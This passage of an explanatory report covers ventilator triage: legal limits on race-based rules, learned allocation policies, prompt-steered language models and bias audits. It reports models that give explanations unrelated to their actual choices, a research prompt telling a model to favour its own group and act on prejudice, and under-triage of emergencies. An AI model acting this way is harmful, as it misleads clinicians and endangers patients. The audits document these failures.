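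A hospital would struggle to explain why it had not measured poverty, illness or access to care directly, even if it argued that saving lives is more urgent than filling a class or helping restaurants. Points, reserves and lottery weights based on race are therefore all very likely unlawful. The 2026 change removed a regulation that a hospital might have cited in its defense, but restoring it would not remove the limits on using race, which come from the Constitution and Title VI itself.

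Triage tools can still adjust for neighborhood deprivation, with some legal risk. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld a Boston plan that distributed places at selective public schools partly by zip code, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 2024. A court could treat ventilators differently from school places, but the case shows that a neutral geographic rule can survive even when officials know it will change the racial mix of recipients. The attorney general's July 2025 guidance is stricter and treats geographic targeting as suspect if officials choose areas for their racial composition.

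A hospital's reasons for choosing an index therefore matter. It has a reasonable defense if its records show that it consistently aimed to offset poverty, but it would lose that defense by tuning the Area Deprivation Index (ADI) cut-off to reach a racial target. The Social Vulnerability Index is a riskier choice than the ADI because its inputs include race and ethnicity.

A modest lottery weight among patients with similar prospects is the easiest of the three uses of the ADI to defend. It leaves everyone in the lottery a chance and causes few additional deaths if their prospects really are similar. Points can move a patient with much worse prospects up the queue, and so can a reserve, depending on the order in which it is filled. The hospital would also need to correct SOFA scores for disability before identifying ties, because a disabled patient with an inflated score might otherwise be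 left out of the lottery.

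## Allocation policies learned from patient data

In the rules described so far, a committee chooses the points, cut-offs and tie-breakers. A learned allocation policy instead comes from a program that uses the records of past patients to search for the decisions that would have produced the best results. The policy then determines, day by day, who gets a ventilator and who keeps one. People still have to define a good result, so the value weights are now in the training target instead of the ranking formula, and a hospital usually can't change them without training the policy again.

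Two designs for allocating ventilators, from 2021 and 2023, use a Markov decision process, a model of repeated decisions. The model specifies the conditions a patient can be in, the choices available, the chance of moving from one condition to another, and a penalty or reward for each outcome.

### A decision tree trained on COVID-19 patients

Grand-Clément and colleagues wanted a policy that staff could read and the public could debate. They used the records of 807 COVID-19 patients who went on ventilators at Montefiore hospitals in the Bronx in spring 2020, two-thirds of whom died. Their model keeps the first three decision times in New York's guidelines (0, 48 and 120 hours). The simplest version uses only the patient's SOFA score and whether it is rising or falling. A second version adds age, and a third adds age, body mass index and chronic illnesses. At each decision time, the model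 either gives the patient a ventilator (or continues treatment) or excludes the patient.

The program looks for the policy with the lowest expected penalty. The penalty is 1 for a survivor and 100 for a death, and both grow by 10% for each later stage at which treatment ends. Excluding a patient multiplies the penalty for a survivor by 1.5 and divides the penalty for a death by 1.5. The death of a patient who never got a ventilator therefore counts as about 67, presumably because that patient did not use a machine someone else needed. The model handles one patient at a time, so the shortage affects training only through these penalties.

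Suppose 99% of excluded patients die, so that excluding someone at the start carries a penalty of about 66. For a patient who would finish treatment within 48 hours, giving the ventilator carries a lower penalty if the risk of death is below about 66%. For a patient who would need more than 120 hours, the limit falls to about 54%. The 10% increase therefore counts longer treatment against a patient, a practice the federal settlement with Utah barred. The increase was also unnecessary, because the program produced the same trees when the researchers varied the multiplier from 1 (no increase) to 4.8.

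The algorithm starts at the last decision and works backward. At each stage it searches for the decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, with the lowest expected loss given the trees already chosen for later stages. An easier method would find the best unrestricted policy and then fit trees to it, but its early decisions would rely on later ones that the trees no longer make. The backward method does not guarantee the best possible trees either.

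The SOFA-only version produced a rule that staff could apply without a computer. The rule excludes patients who score 11 or more at the start, or 10 or more at either reassessment. The table shows simulated deaths with 180 ventilators, although the hospitals actually used up to 253.

| Rule | Deaths | Deaths caused by the shortage |
|---|---|---|
| First-come, first-served | 585.3 | 42.3 |
| New York guidelines | 582.9 | 39.9 |
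| SOFA-only tree | 574.1 | 31.1 |
| Unrestricted SOFA-only policy | 568.5 | 25.5 |

The tree prevented about 22% of the deaths that the shortage caused under New York's rule. Restricting the policy to a tree that people can read led to 5.6 more deaths than under the unrestricted policy.

New York's rule did worse than random choice at the first decision. More than 40% of the patients it excluded then would have survived on a ventilator, compared with 32.7% of all patients. The design of the simulation may partly explain this, because it followed the guidelines in giving no ventilator to anyone with a SOFA score of 0, although doctors had ventilated every patient in the data. Some of the tree's advantage could come simply from treating these patients.

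Adding age made the results worse. At 180 ventilators, the tree that used age excluded about 234 patients, compared with 192 for the SOFA-only tree, and more patients died. Grand-Clément and colleagues suggest that age may be a poor predictor of death from COVID-19. Their own data make this doubtful, since patients who died were on average six years older than those who survived. Age also strongly predicted death in the larger Rochester study. A better explanation, which they also mention, is that dividing 807 patients into more categories left too few in each for reliable estimates. The result is a good reason not to add age to a model built from little data, but it doesn't show that age is uninformative.

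### A reinforcement-learning system for the whole hospital

In reinforcement learning, a program learns through repeated trials which actions bring the most reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Healthcare Resources* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to 11,773 ventilator admissions at one health system. The researchers trained the program on patients from March 2020 to July 2021 and tested it on 5,271 later patients.

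The state describes every patient in intensive care at once. It contains 38 measurements per patient, including vital signs, SOFA grades and chronic illnesses, and records who is on a ventilator. It also keeps running totals of how many Asian, Black, Hispanic and white patients have needed a ventilator and how many have received one. The action is a yes-or-no decision for each bed on whether to assign a ventilator. In the main version, the system cannot assign more ventilators than the hospital has or take one away from a patient who still needs it.

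During training, about 12 new patients arrive each simulated day. Those who get a ventilator follow the course in their real records, and those who don't are assumed to die. The system learns to estimate how much future reward depends on giving each patient a ventilator, then gives the free machines to the patients with the largest estimates. The daily reward is:

reward = (survivors − deaths) − 0.1 × ventilators in use − λ × racial imbalance

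The weight λ (lambda) sets how much racial balance counts. The imbalance is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is the sum, over all groups, of the group's share of patients times the logarithm of the ratio of that share to the group's share of ventilators. It is zero when the two shares match for every group. The paper's formula adds this term, which would reward inequality, but the text calls it a penalty and the results fit that description, so an auditor should check the sign in the code.

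The penalty for ventilator use also counts treatment time against patients. In the earlier example, Patient E had a 0.80 chance of survival and needed 15 days, while the competing patients had a 0.70 chance and needed five days each. Ignoring the system's small discount for later rewards, giving E a ventilator raises the expected reward by 1.6 but incurs a penalty of 1.5, for a net gain of 0.1. The net gain for each of the others is 0.9, so the system would rank E below them, although Utah's terms would put E first. When Li and colleagues removed the penalty, survival fell by only 0.8 percentage points, so a hospital could drop it with little loss of survival. The system might still learn to prefer short stays, because they free ventilators for other patients.

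The next table shows results with 40 ventilators and a peak demand of 85. Survival is a percentage of the patients who would have lived without a shortage. The other columns show the share of each group that got a ventilator and the selection-rate ratio, which here is the lowest group's share divided by the highest group's, averaged over ten runs.

| Rule | Survival | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White | Ratio |
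|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 75.2% | 75.0% | 75.7% | 76.1% | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Decision tree | 76.2% | 79.6% | 75.1% | 77.3% | 75.6% | 94.4% |
| Youngest first | 77.2% | 75.6% | 81.7% | 84.4% | 72.9% | 86.4% |
| SOFA bands | 80.9% | 75.1% | 73.6% | 78.7% | 79.1% | 92.4% |
| SOFA, illness and age | 82.0% | 77.9% | 74.3% | 82.0% | 78.8% | 90.7% |
| Learned, λ = 0 | 84.8% | 78.0% | 72.5% | 81.7% | 84.5% | 86.9% |
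| Learned, λ = 1,000 | 85.4% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 81.3% | 82.8% | 95.2% |

The decision tree in this table is the Montefiore version that uses SOFA, age and body mass index. It barely beat a lottery on these new patients, of whom only about 12% had COVID-19 and 25% died. Grand-Clément and colleagues had warned that each new patient population would need a newly trained model, and this result supports that warning.

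The reinforcement-learning system did much better than the SOFA bands, but the size of its advantage depends on the assumption that every patient without a ventilator dies. In a version that let the system reassign ventilators each day, its lead was 2.8 points under that assumption, 1.9 points if half of those patients died, and 0.5 points if a tenth did. Considering all patients together accounted for only part of the gain. A simpler model that scored each patient separately reached 83.4%, more than halfway from the SOFA bands to the full system.

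### What raising the fairness weight does

Without the fairness term, the system gave ventilators to 84.5% of white patients and 72.5% of Black patients, a wider gap than under the SOFA bands. Black patients in the data were slightly less likely to die than white patients, but they spent longer on ventilators (an average of 5.9 days, compared with 4.3 for white patients), so a system that prioritizes patients with short ventilator stays would tend to disadvantage them. Length of stay can't be the whole explanation, because Hispanic patients needed ventilators longest, at 6.5 days, and 81.7% of them got one.

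A weight of 1,000 gives the two aims comparable force because the imbalance it multiplies is tiny. The imbalance at λ = 0 is about 0.0014, calculated from the rates in the table and the number of test patients in each group. At λ = 1,000, that imbalance subtracts 1.4 points for each day it lasts, while turning one death into a survival adds two points. At λ = 1,000,000, the same imbalance subtracts 1,400 points a day, while saving all 12 of a day's new patients would add only 24.

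In the experiments, raising λ made allocation more equal up to about 1,000, after which survival began to fall. At 1,000,000, the system allocated for racial balance and gave little weight to saving lives. A separate test removed the reward for survival altogether. Survival dropped to 76.0%, close to the lottery's, and the selection-rate ratio was 95.3%, almost the same as at λ = 1,000. Raising λ beyond 1,000 could therefore add little equality.

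The best weight may also change with the shortage. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) compares prioritizing the worst-off patients with prioritizing those who benefit most. In its model, prioritizing the worst-off is better only when they are a small enough share of patients. Once their share exceeds the share of patients the hospital can ventilate, prioritizing those who benefit most is always better. Li and colleagues trained a separate model for each number of ventilators from 1 to 85, but they chose λ = 1,000 from tests at a single shortage level.

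### Whether fairness cost any lives

Li and colleagues concluded that the fairness term did not reduce the system's ability to save lives. Survival was slightly higher with the term (85.4%) than without it (84.8%). This is odd, because adding a second aim should not improve the first if training has already found the policy that saves the most lives. The most likely explanation is that the policy trained without the term (λ = 0) was not the best one. The fairness term did not reduce survival relative to that imperfect policy, but it might relative to a better one.

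The researchers chose a fairness weight of λ = 1,000 because it was the point just before survival started to fall, so the lack of a loss in survival partly reflects that choice. The margins of error cover repeated training runs but not different groups of patients. With daily reassignment, survival was 90.5% with the fairness term and 90.4% without it. At most, the evidence shows that a moderate fairness weight had no measurable effect on total survival at this health system.

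The change in rates works out to about 57 fewer white patients and 53 more Black patients getting ventilators in the test group. Total survival can stay the same if the patients who gain ventilators and those who lose them have similar chances of survival, as patients near a cut-off often do. The paper reports survival only for all patients combined, so it doesn't show how many of each race survived.

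The loss from a term that requires equal shares could be greater in a hospital like those in the Chicago study, where Black patients arrived with much higher SOFA scores. In Rochester, where Herington and colleagues found that most rules already favored Black and Hispanic patients, the same term would have moved some ventilators to white patients.

### Patients the fairness term leaves out

Equal allocation by race does not determine which patients within each race get treatment. Suppose a hospital has 100 Black and 100 white patients, and ten in each group are paralyzed. If a system gives ventilators to 80 patients in each group but to none of the paralyzed patients, it satisfies the fairness term because the racial imbalance is zero. A system could also exclude every patient over age 80 and still satisfy the term.

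Li and colleagues' system has this risk because its inputs include age, dementia and paralysis. About 9% of the patients had some form of paralysis and 5% had dementia, but the paper doesn't report allocation rates for either group, or by age or sex. About 7% of patients fell outside the four racial groups and were not counted in the running totals, so the system could have denied ventilators to all of them without any fairness penalty.

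Adding more terms would help only partly. Because disability data have gaps, a disability term would often have to rely on diagnoses. A penalty is also the wrong form for a legal ban. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns against representing hard clinical exclusions only as large penalties, because a program can accept a penalty if it gains enough reward elsewhere. The same applies to a ban on disability discrimination, so a hospital would do better to build the ban in as a fixed limit, as Li and colleagues did with the number of ventilators.

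### The legal difficulty of a reward based on race

The fairness term requires the hospital to record each patient's race, and the running totals can then affect the next decision. A Black patient may gain priority when Black patients are behind in those totals, while another Black patient in the same condition may not once they have caught up. A court could easily regard this as a self-adjusting racial quota. It would probably apply the strict test that makes racial points and reserved shares very likely unlawful.

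If better prediction could narrow the gap without using race, a hospital could not defend the fair version just by showing that it saved at least as many lives.

The hospital could instead use race only during training and remove it from the finished system. This would put the hospital in a stronger legal position, because no patient's race would directly affect a decision. But someone who lost priority could still argue that the hospital had tuned a neutral formula to reach a racial target. Li and colleagues' design would also need changes, because it uses the racial totals while it runs.

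### Newer methods and use in hospitals

One recent approach improves the survival forecast and leaves the value choices in a written rule. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Prognostic Heterogeneity Among Patients with Identical Illness Severity Scores in Sepsis*, averaged 20 neural networks that predict death or discharge to hospice from routine hospital data. They removed age, sex and weight from the inputs, then used the prediction in place of SOFA-2 in a hospital policy with four priority bands. In simulations at three health systems, with critical care available for about 80% of patients, the policy denied care to 15.5 fewer eventual survivors per 1,000 patients than it did with SOFA-2.

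The racial gap appeared to narrow under the index, although the researchers did not train it toward a racial target. SOFA-2 denied care to 13 more Black than white survivors per 1,000 patients in each group, while the index denied care to four more. The gap grew at the Boston hospital, but the estimates there are too uncertain to show whether the index helped or hurt. At Pittsburgh, the index denied care to 168 more survivors per 1,000 patients over 75. The policy's age tie-breaker caused this difference, which fell to 12 with a lottery in its place and could then be chance. The index's decisions also changed from one hour to the next for about 3% of patients, compared with about 0.5% under SOFA-2. Zhu and colleagues give no results by disability.

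Other researchers still train for fairness directly. *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) tests a method that allocates a care budget between Black and non-Black patients, so a hospital that used it would face the same legal problem. In *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, Tu, Adulyasak and colleagues (2025) studied a kind of fairness that doesn't depend on race. They proved that when everyone competing for a resource has the same prospects, the fair solution is the most efficient policy that ignores who is who. When prospects differ, as they do among real patients, the researchers offer a learned method but no equally simple solution.

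The simulators used for training are changing too. *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that generates realistic patient histories. The average intensive care stay in the model was close to the real one (2.92 days, compared with 2.80), but completed periods of breathing support averaged 20.6 hours, compared with 38.7 in the real data. A ventilator policy trained on such histories could badly underestimate how long patients need the machines. The paper uses the model to study staffing and bed numbers, with beds assigned in order of arrival.

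All the ventilator policies described here have been tested only in simulation. Zhao's review of reinforcement learning across health care found that most of the work relies on old records and is far from routine use. No published evidence shows that a hospital has rationed ventilators with a learned policy, though one could be using a private tool that nobody has written about.

The closest real use of a learned allocation policy was at the Greek border during the pandemic. *Empowering Epidemic Response* (2026) describes a system called Eva that allocated scarce COVID-19 tests among travelers at 40 entry points. Eva could learn from each day's test results, and a poor choice meant a missed infection. A ventilator system cannot safely experiment in this way. The same survey describes a program for moving ventilators between states, which avoids ranking patients but has not been used in practice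 either.

Before using a learned policy, a hospital could run it silently, recording its recommendations without following them. This would test the survival forecasts on current patients and show how often doctors disagreed with the system. It could not show what happens to patients who go without a ventilator, because every patient who needed one would still get it.

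## Language models with adjustable values

A hospital usually has to retrain a learned policy to change its values. Large language models are programs that have learned from huge amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language. A hospital can try to change such a model's values without retraining it by editing the prompt, the text that the model reads before answering. If the hospital adds an instruction such as "save the most people", the same model may rank the same patients differently. Researchers have tested this kind of control since 2024, mostly on short written scenarios. It often works, but a written instruction is much harder to audit than a number.

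### Describing a value in the prompt

In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) chose six attributes, their term for values that affect triage decisions. For each attribute they wrote two descriptions, one to make the model give it a lot of importance and one to make the model give it little. They tested the descriptions on their Medical Triage Alignment dataset, 62 scenarios in which cognitive scientists labeled the answers that reflect a high or low level of an attribute. The last column of the table gives a problem that each attribute could cause in an American hospital.

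| Attribute | Scenarios | What a high setting favors | Possible problem in a hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | 3 | Following the rule even when an exception seems better | Refusing a reasonable modification |
| Fairness | 6 | Ignoring identity, status and past conduct | The low setting favors the decision-maker's own group |
| Risk aversion | 8 | Outcomes that vary less | Lower priority for patients with an uncertain prognosis |
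| Continuing care | 12 | Patients already under treatment | The low setting makes it easier to take a ventilator away |
| Moral desert | 12 | Patients who are blameless or were hurt helping others | Judging how patients have lived |
| Utilitarianism | 21 | The greatest benefit to the group | Bringing back long-term life expectancy |

Some of these problems come from a few words in the instructions. The instruction for high utilitarianism has the model consider a patient's "likely trajectory" after treatment. A model could take that to mean years left or quality of life, and the federal settlements kept both out of triage. The instruction for high moral desert lets the model withhold resources from people hurt through "personal neglect." That could count against someone whose liver failed after years of alcohol addiction, which can be a disability under federal law.

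Hu and colleagues got better results by adding a form of voting. Their software asks the model five times with the high description and five times with the low one. If the hospital wants the high setting, an option gains a vote each time the model picks it under the high description and loses one each time the model picks it under the low description. Suppose the model picks option X three times and option Y twice under the high description, and X all five times under the low one. X gets 3 − 5 = −2 votes and Y gets 2, so Y wins, even though the model mostly chose X under the setting the hospital wanted. The software displays the reasoning from a randomly chosen run that picked the winning answer, which here would be one of the two high-description runs that chose Y.

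A developer can also include in the prompt worked examples of decisions that reflect the value. Hu and colleagues left this for future work, as did Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) in *ALIGN*. That paper describes an open-source system for choosing a model and a value setting and comparing two answers side by side.

In ALIGN's main demonstration, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, and the thief's injuries are more serious. With no value setting, the small model Mistral 7B prioritizes the thief because of those injuries. When the user sets moral desert to high and leaves the medical facts unchanged, the model prioritizes the other person for having more "moral merit." The setting adds moral desert as a third quantity alongside survival and life expectancy, and no hospital can check a moral judgment against later deaths.

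### Making the model score its options

*DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the decision into steps. The model first lists the facts that matter and rates how each one bears on each option. It then weights each fact according to the chosen value, and facts with a weight of 0.3 or less drop out. Finally, it multiplies the ratings by the weights, adds up the results for each option, picks the option with the highest total and writes an explanation.

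Suppose the model rates the thief 0.9 for severity of injury and 0.1 for moral merit, and the other person 0.5 and 0.9. With moral desert set high, it might weight severity at 0.4 and merit at 0.8, so the thief scores 0.44 and the other person 0.92. With moral desert set low, it might weight severity at 0.9 and merit at 0.1. Merit is then left out of the score, and the thief scores 0.81 and the other person 0.45.

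These weights look like a and b in the general formula for triage rules, but the model generates new ones for every case. DecisionFlow's method even allows the same fact to have different weights for two patients in one comparison. A hospital could therefore set the same value for everyone and still find that survival counted for more in one patient's score than in another's. The scores do give an auditor something to inspect beyond the answer itself.

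### How often the setting works

All three studies count an answer as correct if it matches the label for the requested setting. The averages for Hu and colleagues weight the high and low results equally.

| Study | Model and method | High settings | Low settings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Llama 2 13B, no setting | 49.4% | 50.6% | 50.0% |
| Hu and colleagues | Llama 2 13B, description | 79.6% | 76.1% | 77.9% |
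| Hu and colleagues | Llama 2 13B, description and voting | 83.0% | 86.4% | 84.7% |
| Ravichandran and colleagues | Mistral 7B, description | Combined | Combined | 75.0% |
| Ravichandran and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B, description | Combined | Combined | 74.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o, description | 88.0% | 22.0% | 55.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o, description and scoring | 90.5% | 68.0% | 79.3% |

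A model that ignores the setting averages 50%, because in a scenario with two options its one answer matches either the high label or the low one. An average of 75% means that moving the setting from low to high changed the answer as intended in only about half of the scenarios, assuming it never changed the answer the wrong way. By the same arithmetic, the best GPT-4o result means that the answer changed as intended in about 59% of scenarios. In the other 41%, a hospital that changed the setting would get the same decision as before.

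The high settings also look more successful than they are. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o chose the high option 85.5% of the time with no setting at all, so reaching 90.5% took little steering. The low settings are a harder test, and there the scoring steps raised accuracy from 22% to 68%. Part of that gain came from reasoning before answering, because asking GPT-4o to think step by step without scores raised accuracy to 47%. For Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, the scoring method averaged 64.4%, barely better than the 64.0% from taking a majority vote among ordinary answers.

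The original dataset is also very small. Mistral's 83.3% for protocol focus in ALIGN means five correct answers out of six. Ravichandran and colleagues also tested Kaleido-XXL, a separate model that judges how much a stated value supports each option. It had the best average in their study, 82.6%, but scored 50% on fairness, the same score a model would get by ignoring the fairness setting.

Chen and colleagues found frequent labeling errors in the original 62 scenarios, so they revised the scenarios and expanded the set to 200. Their results are therefore not directly comparable with the earlier ones. None of these percentages measures medical quality, since a model that perfectly followed a "low fairness" instruction would score 100%.

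### Military scenarios and civilian patients

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, paid for all three projects. In most of their instructions, Hu and colleagues tell the model that it is assisting with triage in a "military medical" setting. In one scenario from their dataset, six soldiers arrive at a field hospital after an attack. In another, from the expanded dataset, the choice is between evacuating an officer who needs emergency surgery and a civilian who might have information about further attacks.

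A commander may have reasons to count a patient's usefulness to the mission, but a civilian hospital has no such mission to justify ranking patients by status. Even military medicine has a long tradition of refusing to do so. *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) credits the French army surgeon Dominique-Jean Larrey with a rule to treat the most dangerously wounded first "without regard to rank or distinction." The low-fairness instruction does the opposite, telling the model to favor patients with high social status or from its own group and to let its reasoning reflect its "prejudices." Researchers need such an instruction to test whether the setting works in both directions, but a hospital has no lawful use for it if the group is a race or excludes disabled people.

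The decisions also differ, because a medic in these scenarios usually chooses once between two or three options, while a hospital triage team compares dozens of patients, expects more the next day and reassesses those already on ventilators. The scenarios describe injuries in a few sentences, without the SOFA scores and repeated measurements that the team would have. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not connect their results to any clinical outcome.

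Continuing care carries over best to hospital triage. In one of Hu and colleagues' civilian scenarios, an ambulance crew with room for one patient has already loaded an armed robber when it learns that the clerk he shot is in equally serious condition. Set to high continuing care, Llama 2 13B keeps the robber in the ambulance. A hospital faces a similar choice when a new patient has a better chance of survival than someone already on a ventilator. New York's guidelines resolve this choice by specifying when patients are reassessed and which scores matter, but a "low continuing care" setting specifies neither.

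### Why words are harder to audit than weights

With a numerical weight, an auditor can calculate the exact value at which the ranking changes. In the earlier example with one ventilator, it changed at a b of about 0.22. These language models have only "high" and "low" settings, with no defined distance between them, so the auditor has to run many cases and observe the resulting rankings.

The definition of fairness can also differ between systems. Hu and colleagues define it as treating people alike whatever their group, identity or past actions. A hospital could follow that definition and still rank patients by their chance of survival. In DecisionFlow, a high-fairness decision depends solely on "medical needs and urgency," which could put the sickest patient first. Patient C, who has the lowest chance of survival in the earlier example, might therefore rank last under Hu and colleagues'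 fairness setting and first under DecisionFlow's.

Some descriptions overlap. The low-fairness instruction is to favor people who were injured while being virtuous or innocent, which is also what high moral desert means. Other descriptions are hard to follow. Under the instruction for low risk aversion, the model may prefer a better expected outcome even if the total expected value is lower.

Even a clear definition of risk aversion can lead to a choice that the person who set it did not expect. In the field hospital scenario, a doctor can treat three of the six soldiers and leave the other three to an inexperienced colleague, which gives the first three a high chance of survival (say 90%) and the others a low one (say 10%). Or the two can treat everyone together, which gives each soldier a moderate chance (say 50%). Both plans save three people on average, but the number of survivors varies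 less under the first (a variance of 0.54, compared with 1.5). The first plan is therefore the "risk-averse" answer, although a hospital board that voted for risk aversion might not have meant to give three patients a 10% chance.

The model's explanation does not establish how it made its choice. Llama 2 13B chose the first plan and wrote that this would let it focus on the most critical patients, but nothing in the scenario indicates that the doctor's three patients are the most critical. DecisionFlow's calculations can also fail to account for the model's choice. In one emergency room case, the model calculated 1.26 for the first option and 1.17 for the second, then chose the second despite its lower score. Ordinary software could prevent that error by doing the final comparison, but it could not correct the ratings and weights. When three people checked 80 DecisionFlow cases, they found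 the most mistakes in the step that assigns weights and discards facts, which is where the chosen value enters the calculation.

Both Hu and colleagues and Ravichandran and colleagues report results for one attribute at a time, but a real triage rule has to combine several, which adds more uncertainty. An instruction to value both protocol and fairness leaves open what the model should do when they conflict, which a formula with two weights would specify.

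### Stating the trade-off as a ratio

A prompt can also state a value judgment as a number. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, told models how many times worse it was to miss an emergency than to send someone to the emergency department unnecessarily. If missing an emergency is R times as bad, the model should refer anyone whose chance of having one is above 1/(1 + R). The threshold is about 17% at a ratio of 5 to 1 and about 9% at 10 to 1, so a patient with a 12% chance should be referred at 10 to 1 but not at 5 to 1.

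To check whether a model followed the ratio, the researchers asked it for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. They then calculated the ratio that best explained the model's recommendations. If a model told to use 10 to 1 referred only patients it had given more than a 25% chance of needing emergency care, it would actually be using a ratio of 3 to 1.

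The tests covered six models, each at three levels of reasoning before the answer: GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, and V4 Pro and V4 Flash from DeepSeek. On 1,248 written cases, the GPT and DeepSeek models followed the requested ratios closely when they used reasoning, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. Without reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly responded to the ratios. The Claude models moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios. The same sentence requesting a ratio can therefore produce quite different trade-offs in different products. Leaving that sentence out doesn't avoid the problem, because the ratios implied by the models' default answers also varied by model and reasoning level.

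In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on 60 clinician-written cases, each in 16 versions, and reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that it gave insufficiently urgent advice in 52% of clear emergencies. Yamin and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, could distinguish emergencies from other cases very well. Telling it that a missed emergency was five or ten times worse than an unnecessary referral raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50%, without increasing unnecessary referrals. The model's default trade-off between these two errors therefore explains much of the service's failure, but not all of it. Even at the same rate of false alarms, the service caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would predict.

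An audit can also go out of date quickly. By July 2026 the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues had tested was no longer publicly available. OpenAI had not disclosed that version's full instructions, so Yamin and colleagues could only approximate it. A hospital that buys access to a model should therefore expect to repeat its tests whenever the vendor changes the model or its hidden instructions.

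A ratio is not yet a rule for allocating ventilators. Each patient in this study faced a separate decision, so sending one to the emergency department did not deny a place to another. Most of the models' probabilities were also poorly calibrated. Yamin and colleagues suggest having clinicians review a sample of local cases and choosing the threshold that works best on them, which can be done outside the model. A similar design for ventilators would take only a survival estimate from the model and rank patients with a written formula, so the value weights would again be explicit numbers. The hospital would still have to check the estimates by race and disability.

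### Audits that change the patient's background

Most audits of language models in triage give a model the same case twice with one detail changed. In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 72B, on 500 emergency cases written by another model. They gave each case 23 backgrounds, varying gender, race, income, housing and sexual orientation, and added a version with no background. Each model answered four questions about every version, for 432,000 answers in all.

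The effect on urgency was small. Across the models, Black, Native American, homeless and transgender patients scored 0.015 to 0.018 higher on a scale from 0 (not urgent) to 1 (urgent). The largest differences were in mental health. GPT-4o, for instance, was 73.3% more likely to recommend a mental health assessment for a homeless patient than for the same patient with no background given.

Omar and colleagues published a larger version in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, with 1,000 cases, 32 backgrounds and more than 1.7 million answers from nine models, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). It again found that models directed Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients toward urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often. The models also recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for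 responsible AI in healthcare* notes that these patterns appeared in all nine models and remained after correction for multiple comparisons.

Being rated more urgent may help a patient in an emergency department, where the sickest usually go first, but in a ventilator queue ranked by expected survival, seeming sicker would lower a patient's priority, as SOFA's errors do for some Black patients. Because the cases were invented and had no real outcomes, they can show that a model's answers differ by group but not which answer was right.

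Jarrett and colleagues address that problem in a study of real records, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026. They took records from emergency departments at Stanford and at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, and paired patients who had seemed equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) reports that three open-source models, which it does not name, picked the higher-risk patient well over half the time. The researchers then added details to the records and checked whether the models' choices changed. Alexander's *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (2026) reports 18 kinds of detail and 221,556 comparisons in total.

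Describing the patient who would get worse as a frequent visitor made the models switch their choice away from that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons. Mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. These are the worst results for any combination of model and hospital, so the typical effect was smaller. Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift.

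Stigmatizing descriptions did more harm than neutral ones in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But the published examples differ in medical facts as well as tone. One compares opioid use disorder "on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today," and a doctor might reasonably respond to those differently. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the facts in the description. Responding differently is still a harmful error whenever it moves the patient who is about to deteriorate down the queue.

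Random variation can also look like bias, since a language model may answer the same question differently when asked twice. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit that swaps patients' gender, therefore treats changed answers as systematic only if they occur in more than 5% of pairs. An audit that reports only the net gap can also miss changes that cancel each other out. *EQUITRIAGE* describes an earlier study of more than 150,000 admissions in Bordeaux, where identical cases got a less urgent score about 2.1% more often when the patient was described as female. A gap of about that size could arise if describing patients as female made 6% of scores less urgent and 4% more urgent, in which case 10% of the scores would have changed.

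Human triage is also unequal. Basu cites a study of 5.3 million visits to 21 emergency departments in which staff assigned the wrong level of urgency 32.2% of the time, and gave Black patients too low a level about 19% more often than white patients. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, found that language models handled missing data and changes in the patient population better than older prediction software did. A hospital should compare a model with its own staff on the same patients, because percentages from such different studies are not comparable.

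### Disability, age and ventilators

None of these results isolates the effect of a long-standing disability like Patient B's neuromuscular disease. The closest evidence is the effect of a psychiatric history, since a serious psychiatric condition can be a disability under federal law. Jarrett and colleagues included age among the details they added, but UT Southwestern gives no separate result for it. Omar and colleagues kept each patient's age the same across all backgrounds. These audits therefore provide the least evidence about disability and age, the two traits that shaped most of the federal settlements.

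Leaving these traits out of the value setting may not keep them out of the decision. A language model that reads doctors' notes will find references to wheelchairs, home ventilators, dementia and age throughout. If the model can read a patient's age or diagnosis, the federal duty to identify such tools and reduce their risk of discrimination very probably applies. A hospital that writes its own value instructions has customized the tool.

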